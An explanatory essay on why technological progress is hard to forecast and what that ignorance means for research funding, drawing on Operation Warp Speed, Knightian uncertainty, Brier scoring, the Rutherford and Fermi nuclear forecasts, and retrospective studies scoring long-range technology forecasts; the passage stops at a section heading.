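# Why scientific and technological progress is hard to extrapolate, and what that ignorance does to research funding

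## What does extrapolating progress mean, and why does research funding depend on it?

Extrapolating progress means predicting how a technology or a branch of science will develop by assuming that its past trend will continue. Governments, foundations and companies rely on such predictions whenever they pay for research, because they spend the money years before they see results. They have to guess which problems can be solved, how soon, and by which approach.

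In May 2020 the United States government had to make a guess of this kind against a deadline when it launched Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments. The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop. The programme eventually funded three methods, which vaccine makers call platforms because each can be used against many diseases. A protein vaccine injects a purified piece of the virus. A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions for that piece into the body's cells, which then make it. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions in a droplet of fat instead of a virus. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, the protein method was proven, but no licensed vaccine had yet used either of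 the other two.

A funder who knew which of the three platforms would win would put the whole budget on it. The officials did not know, so they backed two candidates on each platform. The contract values in the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020) add up to about $6.0 billion for mRNA, $3.7 billion for protein and $2.7 billion for viral vectors. These sums are a poor guide to the odds the officials gave each platform in May, because they date from late December 2020, after the first trial results, and mix development money with advance purchases of doses.

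### Four things a forecast can claim

A forecast about a technology can concern whether it is possible, when it will arrive, which route will lead to it, or what effects it will have. People don't usually separate these questions in conversation, but the vaccine programme's selection rules covered most of them. A candidate needed early laboratory or trial data suggesting that it could be safe and effective, which required a judgement about possibility. Officials also had to judge timing, because the candidate had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020 and give results by the middle of 2021. They judged the route by considering only four platforms.

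GAO described the hoped-for effects in February 2021. Once enough people were immune, typically 70 to 90 percent of a population, the virus would spread less easily, and restaurants and theatres could safely fill again.

A forecast made in 2020 could have been right on some of the four questions and wrong on others. Regulators authorised the two mRNA vaccines on 11 and 18 December 2020, inside the deadline. A protein vaccine reached the American market only in July 2022, the fourth vaccine to do so, according to *FDA green-lights Novavax vaccine as COVID-19 levels rise*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Someone who said in 2020 that a protein vaccine could be made was right, but would have been wrong about both route and timing if they had added that it would come first because the method was the proven one. By that July, a new subvariant able to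 evade the protection from vaccines and earlier infection was driving another surge, so even a forecaster who had named the week of the first authorisation could have misjudged how far vaccines would end the epidemic.

We should expect skill to be patchy in this way. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight observed that people who foresee well in one kind of problem may do badly in another, and he singled out the difference between judging human conduct and judging natural phenomena. Whether a vaccine is possible depends mostly on biology. Its effects depend a good deal on what people do. In July 2022, for example, only about a third of Americans aged five and over had taken a first booster dose. A vaccine's timing depends on biology, human behavior and factories.

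### The vocabulary of forecasting

Extrapolation is the simplest forecasting method. For example, a planner in 2020 who knew only that vaccines take about ten years to develop would have extrapolated that a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive around 2030.

A related idea is the reference class, the set of past cases whose success rate serves as a starting estimate for a new case. If 60 of the last 100 vaccines to enter large trials had been approved, the starting estimate for the next one would be 60%. Choosing the class is hard because a case can belong to several, and their success rates don't determine which one to use. An mRNA vaccine in 2020 belonged both to the class of all vaccines, which had many successes, and to the class of mRNA vaccines, which had no licensed product.

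Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Weather forecasters were early to check their calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain made at the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, since rain was still more frequent when the stated chance was higher.

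The same paper introduced the measure now called the Brier score. In its common modern form, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Brier's original version also adds the squared error on the opposite outcome, which doubles these figures and makes the scale run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version was used.

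When the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified certainty "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster says 100% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

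A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. A funder who gives three routes the same base rate is likewise well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help decide which route to fund.

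A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project gave the name to its most accurate two percent, typically volunteers who had spent a year putting probabilities on questions about elections, treaties and wars. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that people who did well on one type of question tended to do well on others, across regions and across short and long durations, which is somewhat at odds with Knight's view. But these questions were all about world affairs, mostly months to a year ahead, so the finding doesn't show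 whether the same people could pick a vaccine platform.

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as "an even chance by 2035 that AI can do any job a person can do at a computer." Two people may share a timeline but disagree completely about the technical route or about what would happen to the economy afterwards.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

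These tools all produce or grade probabilities, but probabilities can have very different bases. Knight used the term "risk" for cases where the frequency of each outcome can be calculated or is known from records, and where grouping many cases together makes the total predictable. His example was a champagne producer, who cannot tell which bottles will burst but treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labour, because a nearly constant share of them does. Similarly, a fire insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn, but can budget for the fires across thousands of houses.

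Knight contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will estimate how the venture will turn out, and will probably have an opinion of how good the estimate is. But there is no set of near-identical factory extensions in which to count successes and failures. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for this situation, where people lack a sound basis for grouping the case with others.

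Research funding involves both risk and uncertainty, in Knight's sense of the terms. A foundation that makes a thousand similar small grants a year, and knows from its records that about one in ten leads to something useful, faces risk and can plan around it. The officials who chose vaccine platforms in 2020 were much closer to facing uncertainty, where the odds can't be calculated from past cases.

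Knight acknowledged that the line between measurable and unmeasurable odds is not sharp, since anyone content with loose resemblances can always put together a class of similar cases. He also granted that the distinction makes no practical difference to a single decision, because people act on whatever odds seem best to them. It is still worth keeping, mainly because it affects how far to trust the number. A 70% estimate based on ten thousand house fires looks the same in a budget memo as one based on a single expert's hunch, but only the hunch calls for a fallback plan in case the estimate is badly off.

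Knight also noticed that one could narrow the gap by collecting a single person's judgements across many situations, rather than collecting similar situations, and checking how often the judgements were right. He thought people constantly did a rough version of this when deciding whose opinion to rely on. Forecasting tournaments do it formally, by scoring each forecast. When a superforecaster gives a 70% chance to an event next spring, that figure has some of the reliability of an insurance table, even if the event is unique, because the forecaster has a record on many other questions. That reliability extends only to questions like those in the record. Few people have a scored record of predicting which of three research programmes will succeed in fifteen years, partly because each prediction takes fifteen years to score.

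Policy analysts call a further level of uncertainty deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research organisation where much of this work began, says that experts or interested parties may not know, or may not agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, what probabilities to attach to its key variables, or how to value the possible results. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, used sustainable development as their example. They proposed asking which actions today fit our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

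By this standard, the vaccine decision was fairly easy. Everyone agreed on what success would look like, and a candidate would either protect people or fail to. The effects of very capable AI are a harder case because informed people disagree about what belongs on the list of possible outcomes.

### Known and unrecognised ignorance

Ignorance of any of these kinds may be known or unrecognised. A funder with known ignorance realises it can't tell which projects will work and plans accordingly, while one with unrecognised ignorance decides as if it knew. For example, two funders may have the same evidence about three vaccine platforms. One spreads its money across all three, while the other funds only the protein method because it considers that method proven, and doesn't realise it is guessing.

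Knight described how a person can form an estimate, attach some confidence to it, and then treat the outcome as certain after making a decision. He added that the confidence people feel in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are. Uncertainty is probably even easier to lose in an organisation. If an adviser says "protein, probably" and a manager writes "protein" in the plan, the people who set next year's budget can't tell that the adviser was unsure.

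When funders admit that they don't know which route will work, it can make sense to fund several. Suppose that each of three routes has an even chance of working, that a third of the budget is enough to give each a fair trial, and that the failures are unrelated. Funding all three instead of one reduces the chance that nothing works from one in two to one in eight. In *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021), General Gustave Perna gave the Senate a similar reason for Operation Warp Speed's use of several vaccine platforms, saying that it reduced the risk that problems with safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling would make the whole effort fail.

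But this reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that failures are unrelated. All six vaccines trained the immune system on the same target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. If the spike had been a bad target, all three platforms would have failed together. A funder can openly admit not knowing which platform is best and still not think to ask whether the target is a good one.

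Spreading money across several routes also leaves less for each. The economist Richard Nelson studied this trade-off for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for running rival projects side by side clearest when the advance sought is large, considerable uncertainty remains about which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Engineers and accountants can estimate the size of the advance and the cost of a prototype. The uncertainty depends on what the funder knows, and a funder who misjudges it will misapply the rule, perhaps cutting off the route that would have worked.

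This view implies that expert predictions of technology often fail, and that funders who do not admit this send money and effort to the wrong work. People tend to treat these two claims as a single complaint, but the second does not follow from the first. Experts could be wrong most of the time, and funders who knew this could hedge and lose little. Funders also misallocate money for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as politics or habit. A long list of failed predictions would show that experts can be wrong, and a scored record would show how often. To show that research suffered, one would have to compare what funders supported with what they would have supported if they had admitted their doubts.

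## What do the famous failed predictions about technology prove?

People who argue that experts misjudge technology usually rely on a few stories, most of them about nuclear energy and flight. Retellings have left out details that affect how much the stories prove.

### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, reportedly told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that splitting atoms was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reprints the next day's account in The Times.

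Rutherford was discussing a new machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built to fire protons, which are positively charged particles, at atoms. He was right about that machine. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but hits were so rare that the machine used much more energy than it produced.

It is harder to say how broadly Rutherford meant the remark, because the versions differ. In one, it applies only to "the means at present at our disposal", which makes it true. In *Reminiscences* (1968), by the physicist Leo Szilard, the editors quote another from a biography, in which Rutherford believes we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the talk in the journal Nature, he dismissed hopes of atomic power as "the merest moonshine" but expected the neutron,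 a newly found particle with no charge, to become a powerful research tool. A cable in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, went further than the London account, reporting that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

Szilard, who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. As he crossed Southampton Row, he thought that some element might give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Each of those could split another atom, so the number would double at every step. Edward Teller, another physicist, calculated in an interview for Web of Stories that there would be about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. A large enough lump of the right element would keep the reaction going by itself.

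The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that Szilard had this idea "the very next morning". *Moonshine*, the first chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, also gives 12 September. But the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it two weeks after the Times report, and Szilard himself wrote only "the Fall of 1933" in *England 1933*, a draft from 1960.

Szilard had little to go on, which matters more than the exact day. He didn't know which element would work. His candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He applied for a patent in 1934, but the physicists he approached were not enthusiastic. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, dates the missing discovery to December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei can split. So it took about five years, not one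 night, for anyone to find a workable way to do what Rutherford had dismissed.

### Fermi's ten per cent

When Szilard heard that uranium nuclei could be split, he wanted to know whether the splitting released spare neutrons. In 1939 his colleague Isidor Rabi put the idea to Enrico Fermi, one of the leading nuclear physicists of the time, who replied "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. On 2 December 1942 Fermi led the experiment in Chicago that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

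The estimate of ten per cent may have been reasonable. Teller recalled that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether the extra neutrons existed. Fermi later said that a slightly higher or lower probability of neutron emission might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. He and Szilard worked in separate teams at Columbia University to measure that probability.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more critical of Fermi. It treats "Nuts!" as a gut reaction to an idea that sounded crazy, and asks what physical argument could have justified it. That may be a fair reading of Fermi's first answer, but the criticism is weaker against his second, since an estimate of ten per cent left plenty of room for being wrong.

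### Flight, fifty years or ten million

In 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903.

The New York Times was further off. On 9 October 1903, just after Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft had fallen into the Potomac, an editorial writer said a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away. The Wrights flew on 17 December. This is probably the funniest of the failed predictions and the least useful, because the writer was not an expert on flight and got the figure by comparing engineers with the evolution of birds' wings, apparently as a joke at Langley's expense. The editorial shows how a newspaper treated a public failure, but it is almost no evidence of how well engineers could forecast.

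### Why the people closest to a breakthrough might miss it

Ord draws a modest lesson from the Rutherford, Fermi and Wright stories. He thinks we ought to be sceptical of a technology that an eminent scientist confidently dismisses, "but not to bet our lives against it", because scientists' record on such predictions is not good enough.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had used the same stories in 2017 to make a stronger claim. He argued that Wright and Fermi knew as much about their problems as anyone alive, so if they couldn't see success coming two or three years ahead, people with average knowledge of the field had even less chance. He suggested that an expert who says "fifty years" mostly means that they don't see how to do it, and they can feel the same way two years before a breakthrough. Experts also judge how hard the work is by today's tools, which then improve.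 He reads Rutherford's remark as an example of this. He concluded that people can rarely predict with confidence when a big development will come more than a year or two ahead, and that they should prepare for advanced AI before experts agree it is close.

Yudkowsky's point about "fifty years" is that experts' forecasts may not reveal how close a breakthrough is, even if most of them are correct. Suppose experts said "at least twenty years away" every year for the fifty years before a breakthrough. They would be right for the first thirty years and wrong for the last twenty, which is better than a coin toss, but nobody could use the statement to tell how close the breakthrough was. Yudkowsky grants that people who called flight decades away were often correct. But the stories come only from the last few years before success, so they do not show that experts generally repeat the same forecast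 like this.

The chain-reaction story also includes a successful forecast. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* uses it to argue that someone can sometimes recognise that a technology is possible before everyone else does. Szilard did, but that would not have been much help to a government official in 1934, who would have had to weigh Rutherford's view against that of an obscure refugee who suspected the wrong element.

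### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Experts have also been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they were nowhere near that. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

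Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the more extreme forecast is in doubt as a quotation, and Rutherford's "moonshine" remark has a similar problem.

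Some forecasts about nanotechnology also failed. In 1995 Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular assemblers (machines that would build objects atom by atom), gave 2015 as a rough date for the arrival of one. Yudkowsky himself, in his late teens and early twenties, thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Neither forecast came true. The US National Science Foundation's milder 2001 forecast, of a trillion-dollar market for nanotechnology by about 2015, is harder to judge because the result depends on whether one counts the full price of every product with a nanoscale part.

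These people were as close to their subjects as Fermi was to his. Someone who knew only the AI and nanotechnology stories would conclude that experts are too excitable and that funders should discount their promises, while someone who knew only the nuclear and flight stories would conclude the opposite.

### Aird's reply, and the replies to Aird

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, examined the stories behind Ord's and Yudkowsky's argument. He largely agreed with their conclusions but thought the evidence was weaker than the two men had implied. Most of his doubts came from Ord's own footnotes.

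Aird pointed out that it was no coincidence that the idea of a chain reaction came so soon after Rutherford's forecast, because Szilard went looking for one partly out of annoyance at Rutherford's confidence. One commenter replied that this makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. The commenter added that if forecasts regularly provoked their own refutation, the greatest dangers would be the ones experts most firmly denied. Aird conceded some of this but doubted that forecasts backfire systematically.

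The commenter seems right about unpredictability, but both sides probably overstate how much it mattered that Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard. Hahn and Strassmann did not find fission by following up Szilard's idea. Without the speech, physicists would still have learned in early 1939 that uranium splits, and several groups would soon have checked whether the splitting released spare neutrons. Szilard had his idea and his patent earlier because of the speech, but it is much less clear that the reactor came earlier too.

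Aird also raised the possibility that Rutherford was not sincere. The historian John Jenkin argued that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and talked down atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But according to the headline of the New York Times' *Pictures Electrons Speeding in Atom* (1923), he already doubted atomic power ten years earlier, which is equally consistent with a sincere opinion and a long deception. Ord replied that Rutherford's sincerity makes no difference, because the public still couldn't trust what the leading authority told them. Aird disagreed, because if Rutherford was hiding something, the story is a warning about experts who have a reason to conceal their views and weaker evidence about experts who say what they think.

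Aird suggested that Fermi's 10% forecast might have been well calibrated. A 10% forecast of something that then happens gets a terrible Brier score of 0.81, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets that score on about one in ten of their 10% forecasts. We can't tell from a single case whether Fermi was careless or unlucky.

Commenters had two good answers. One was that a forecast can mislead even if the number behind it is sound. Most people hear "remote possibility" as far less than 10%, so if experts who privately believe 10% keep saying "remote", listeners can't learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird's remedy was to ask for a number, as Rabi did. The other answer was that Fermi, less than four years before he ran the reactor, thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. However good his estimate was, most of the information needed to settle the question was missing.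 This is the better reading of the case, and I think most physicists of 1939 would have agreed, since they were still measuring the neutrons released by fission.

Wright's remark is the weakest of the three as a forecast. The only evidence for it is his own account seven years later, when it made his achievement sound more remarkable. He may have invented it, misremembered it or said it in frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, to his brother, so there is little reason to count it as a public forecast, though a commenter reasonably objected that critics can always find some excuse for a failed prediction, and doubted that these cases were any worse than the average twentieth-century forecast.

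### How the stories were chosen

Aird's most damaging objection, which would hold even if every story were accurate, is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably knew of these forecasts because they had failed. If leading experts had made 1,000 confident denials, ten would have been wrong at a 1% error rate and 500 at a 50% error rate. An essayist could find four failures in either case, so finding four doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

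Four denials drawn at random would be far more informative. The chance that all four were wrong would be one in a hundred million if experts were wrong 1% of the time, and one in sixteen if they were wrong half the time. A commenter defended small samples by saying that someone with no idea what a sweet weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird agreed, provided the sweet is picked from the packet at random.

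Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of technologies that broke past trends, argued that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for how often surprises happen. If there have been only about a hundred important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of important technologies have done so. Searching for more examples could only raise the figure. Aird agreed that this was a good point about the most important technologies, which were the ones Ord and Yudkowsky cared about.

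The 2% floor is less certain than it sounds, because it depends on who draws up the list of a hundred technologies and on what counts as a surprise. Aird noted that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had their own nuclear weapons programmes, and that wartime secrecy kept most other people from knowing. Two cases in a hundred are also few to project from. If the next technology arises from the same process as those on the list, the usual 95% interval around the 2% runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The 2% is also a share of technologies, not of forecasts, so a funder cannot use it to judge how often an expert who says "impossible" is wrong.

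### What a funder can take from them

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that a technology must be impossible or distant because a leading expert says so. The nuclear cases come close to being one, even after Aird's corrections, and few people would defend the claim if it were stated outright. A funder should therefore not assign a technology zero probability just because an expert confidently dismisses it.

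A funder can't decide from stories of failed predictions whether to pay for a project that an expert calls impossible, because the stories don't show how often such denials are wrong. Suppose the project costs $1 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. If such denials are wrong 1% of the time, the project is worth $500,000 on average and the funder should decline. If they are wrong 30% of the time, it is worth $15 million on average.

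The famous failed predictions also can't show whether experts lean towards pessimism or optimism, since collectors have found plenty of each. Collectors leave out the denials that held up, such as physicists' correct rejection of every perpetual-motion machine. Striking successes are no better as evidence. H. G. Wells wrote a novel in 1913 that described atomic bombs and placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, which was the right year by Szilard's account. Szilard had read the book in 1932 and taken it for fiction. To estimate an error rate, someone has to gather forecasts without regard to how they turned out, and then score them all.

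## How accurate are technology forecasts when someone scores them?

Several researchers have scored technology forecasts by taking an old book or report and checking its predictions, good and bad. One of the best-known subjects is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The book made Kahn, already a famous nuclear strategist, the leading name in futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

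In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000*. They worked separately, using a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

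About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts direct to homes and pervasive use of computers in business. They gave their worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

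Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than these results justified. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Because that wording is ambiguous, Muehlhauser used the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have taken even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one amount to about 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above that. If they gave each of those 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for giving every innovation 50%. A list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but a set of predictions, although Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

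Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti got a more favourable result in 2018, when they scored forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information again did best, well ahead of those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. Armies take decades to develop major equipment, so these forecasters could probably see many of the systems of 2020 already in development, an advantage Kahn and Wiener lacked when they made forecasts about hibernation.

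A funder could reasonably trust forecasts about information technology more than others, but the two studies that support this are closer to one observation than to two, because both cover the same long period in which computing steadily became cheaper and faster. Anyone who predicted in 1967 or 1995 that this trend would continue would have scored well.

### Hundreds of forecasts, by method and horizon

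The engineer Carie Mullins and her colleagues at a consulting firm scored larger and more varied collections, starting with 300 technology forecasts they analysed for the US Defense Department in 2011. Mullins expanded the study in 2012, and Fye and colleagues published the original results in 2013. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a summary of this work, Mullins (2018) reports that forecasts using quantitative information were more accurate than the rest, and that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Fye and colleagues also reported that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

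The 2018 study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered only forecasts of ten years or more and added subjects such as population and the economy. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and established the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A 1990 forecast for 2000, for example, would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded overall, with rates of 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

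Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones, with success rates of 36% and 34% respectively. This is at least partly because the scoring rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts. A prediction made in 1967 for 2000 can be off by almost ten years in either direction and still pass. If success rates stay level while the allowed error triples, the typical error in years is probably growing too.

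In Mullins's comparison of methods, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion only 16%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so Mullins can't tell how much of the gap is due to the method and how much to that report's subjects, wording or authors. The best-scoring large set, with 19 successes out of 28, came from a NASA report that extrapolated trends in space technology, which may have been an easier subject to forecast.

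Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. This doesn't show that forecasters lean neither towards optimism nor towards pessimism, because the comparison includes only forecasts of events that have since happened. It therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic predictions, such as human hibernation.

Two studies gave the same book, *The Year 2000*, different scores. Mullins's team judged 12 of the 32 forecasts it checked (38%) correct, while Albright's panel judged 45% of its selection correct. The studies chose different forecasts and used different rules to judge them, so neither figure is the book's true accuracy.

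### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser warned against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 study, although his own foundation had paid for it. He had wanted to know how much a grantmaker should rely on forecasts of ten years or more, but he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts.

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle. Here are two forecasts from Mullins's collection:

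| | Forecast from 1972 | Forecast from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" | "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" |
| What a judge must find out | The measured level of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million | How accurate a forecast has to be to count as reliable, which the forecaster did not say |
| Verdict | Wrong, since the level in 2000 was about 370 | None possible |

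Whether even the clear forecast succeeded depends on the scoring rule. Carbon dioxide passed 380 parts per million in about 2005, five years later than predicted in a forecast made 28 years ahead. Mullins's rule allows an error of about eight years over that span, so the forecast succeeded by that standard. Other forecasts are hard to score because a judge can't tell what the forecaster thought was new. The 1964 RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but they had been using one, the bazooka, since 1942.

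Most old forecasts also come without probabilities. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each one a 50% chance and a poor one if they gave each 90%. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different levels of confidence.

Without a baseline, a success rate mostly reflects how daring the forecasts were. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), a website that grades predictions from the technology forum Hacker News, reports that 41% of 5,807 predictions came true cleanly. This is close to Albright's 45% and to Mullins's 37% for technology, but the agreement means very little because the forecasts looked such different distances ahead. One of the forum's predictions, dated 12 November 2026, was that the AI company Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later, whereas Kahn and Wiener were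 forecasting 33 years ahead.

A fair test would compare forecasts with an educated outsider's guesses, or with a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend, on the same questions. Hardly anyone collected such guesses at the time. Mullins reported that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find her model of such a guess convincing. It is hard to say what an uninformed person in 1967 would have predicted about lasers.

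Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. Most long-range forecasting exercises had no plan to check their results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever checked them. Without such checks, forecasters may benefit more from making vivid predictions than correct ones.

Even a flawless study of forecasting might not apply to a funder's own decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff write forecasts into their grant proposals, usually quickly and often imprecisely, because the things that matter most to a grant often take too much work to define exactly. They also rarely have a clear base rate to start from. Muehlhauser's sensible but slow solution was to have the foundation keep making numerical long-range forecasts and score them as they came due.

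### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his earlier research on political experts by asking precise questions with a fixed set of answers. He could then compare the experts with random guessing, which is right half the time when there are two possible answers. Tetlock wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance", though people often cite the research as showing that expert predictions are no better than chance five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected from hearing that claim.

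Results from the later Good Judgment Project were similar over shorter periods. About a year before a question closed, ordinary volunteers' forecasts were on the right side of 50% about as often as random guesses would be, according to results that Muehlhauser reproduces. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance a year ahead, and were about as accurate then as they were four months ahead.

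The longest test so far is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

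On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, partly because the events were rare. Only five of the 42 questions about the 25-year period ended with a new declared nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues therefore used a tougher comparison with an imaginary forecaster who always gave the frequency with which such events went on to happen. The specialists beat this forecaster, even though no real person could have known those frequencies in advance. They outscored the other participants mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not.

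Specialists on border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097, against 0.092 for everyone else, a difference chance could easily explain. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Expertise seems to help long-range forecasters on some slow-moving questions about states but not on others.

This is evidence that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but there is not much of it. The five positive answers came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which were counted in both years. Most respondents finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, and the scale was so coarse that 65% of all the answers in the study were zero. The specialists' advantage also depended on which events happened. It disappeared when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had taken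 place before 2022, and increased when they supposed that Iran had acquired the bomb.

For someone funding research, the larger problem is what the forecasts were about. Nuclear bombs had existed since 1945, so predicting whether Pakistan would test one was very different from predicting an invention. It meant judging a government that was known to be working on one.

### The argument over futurists

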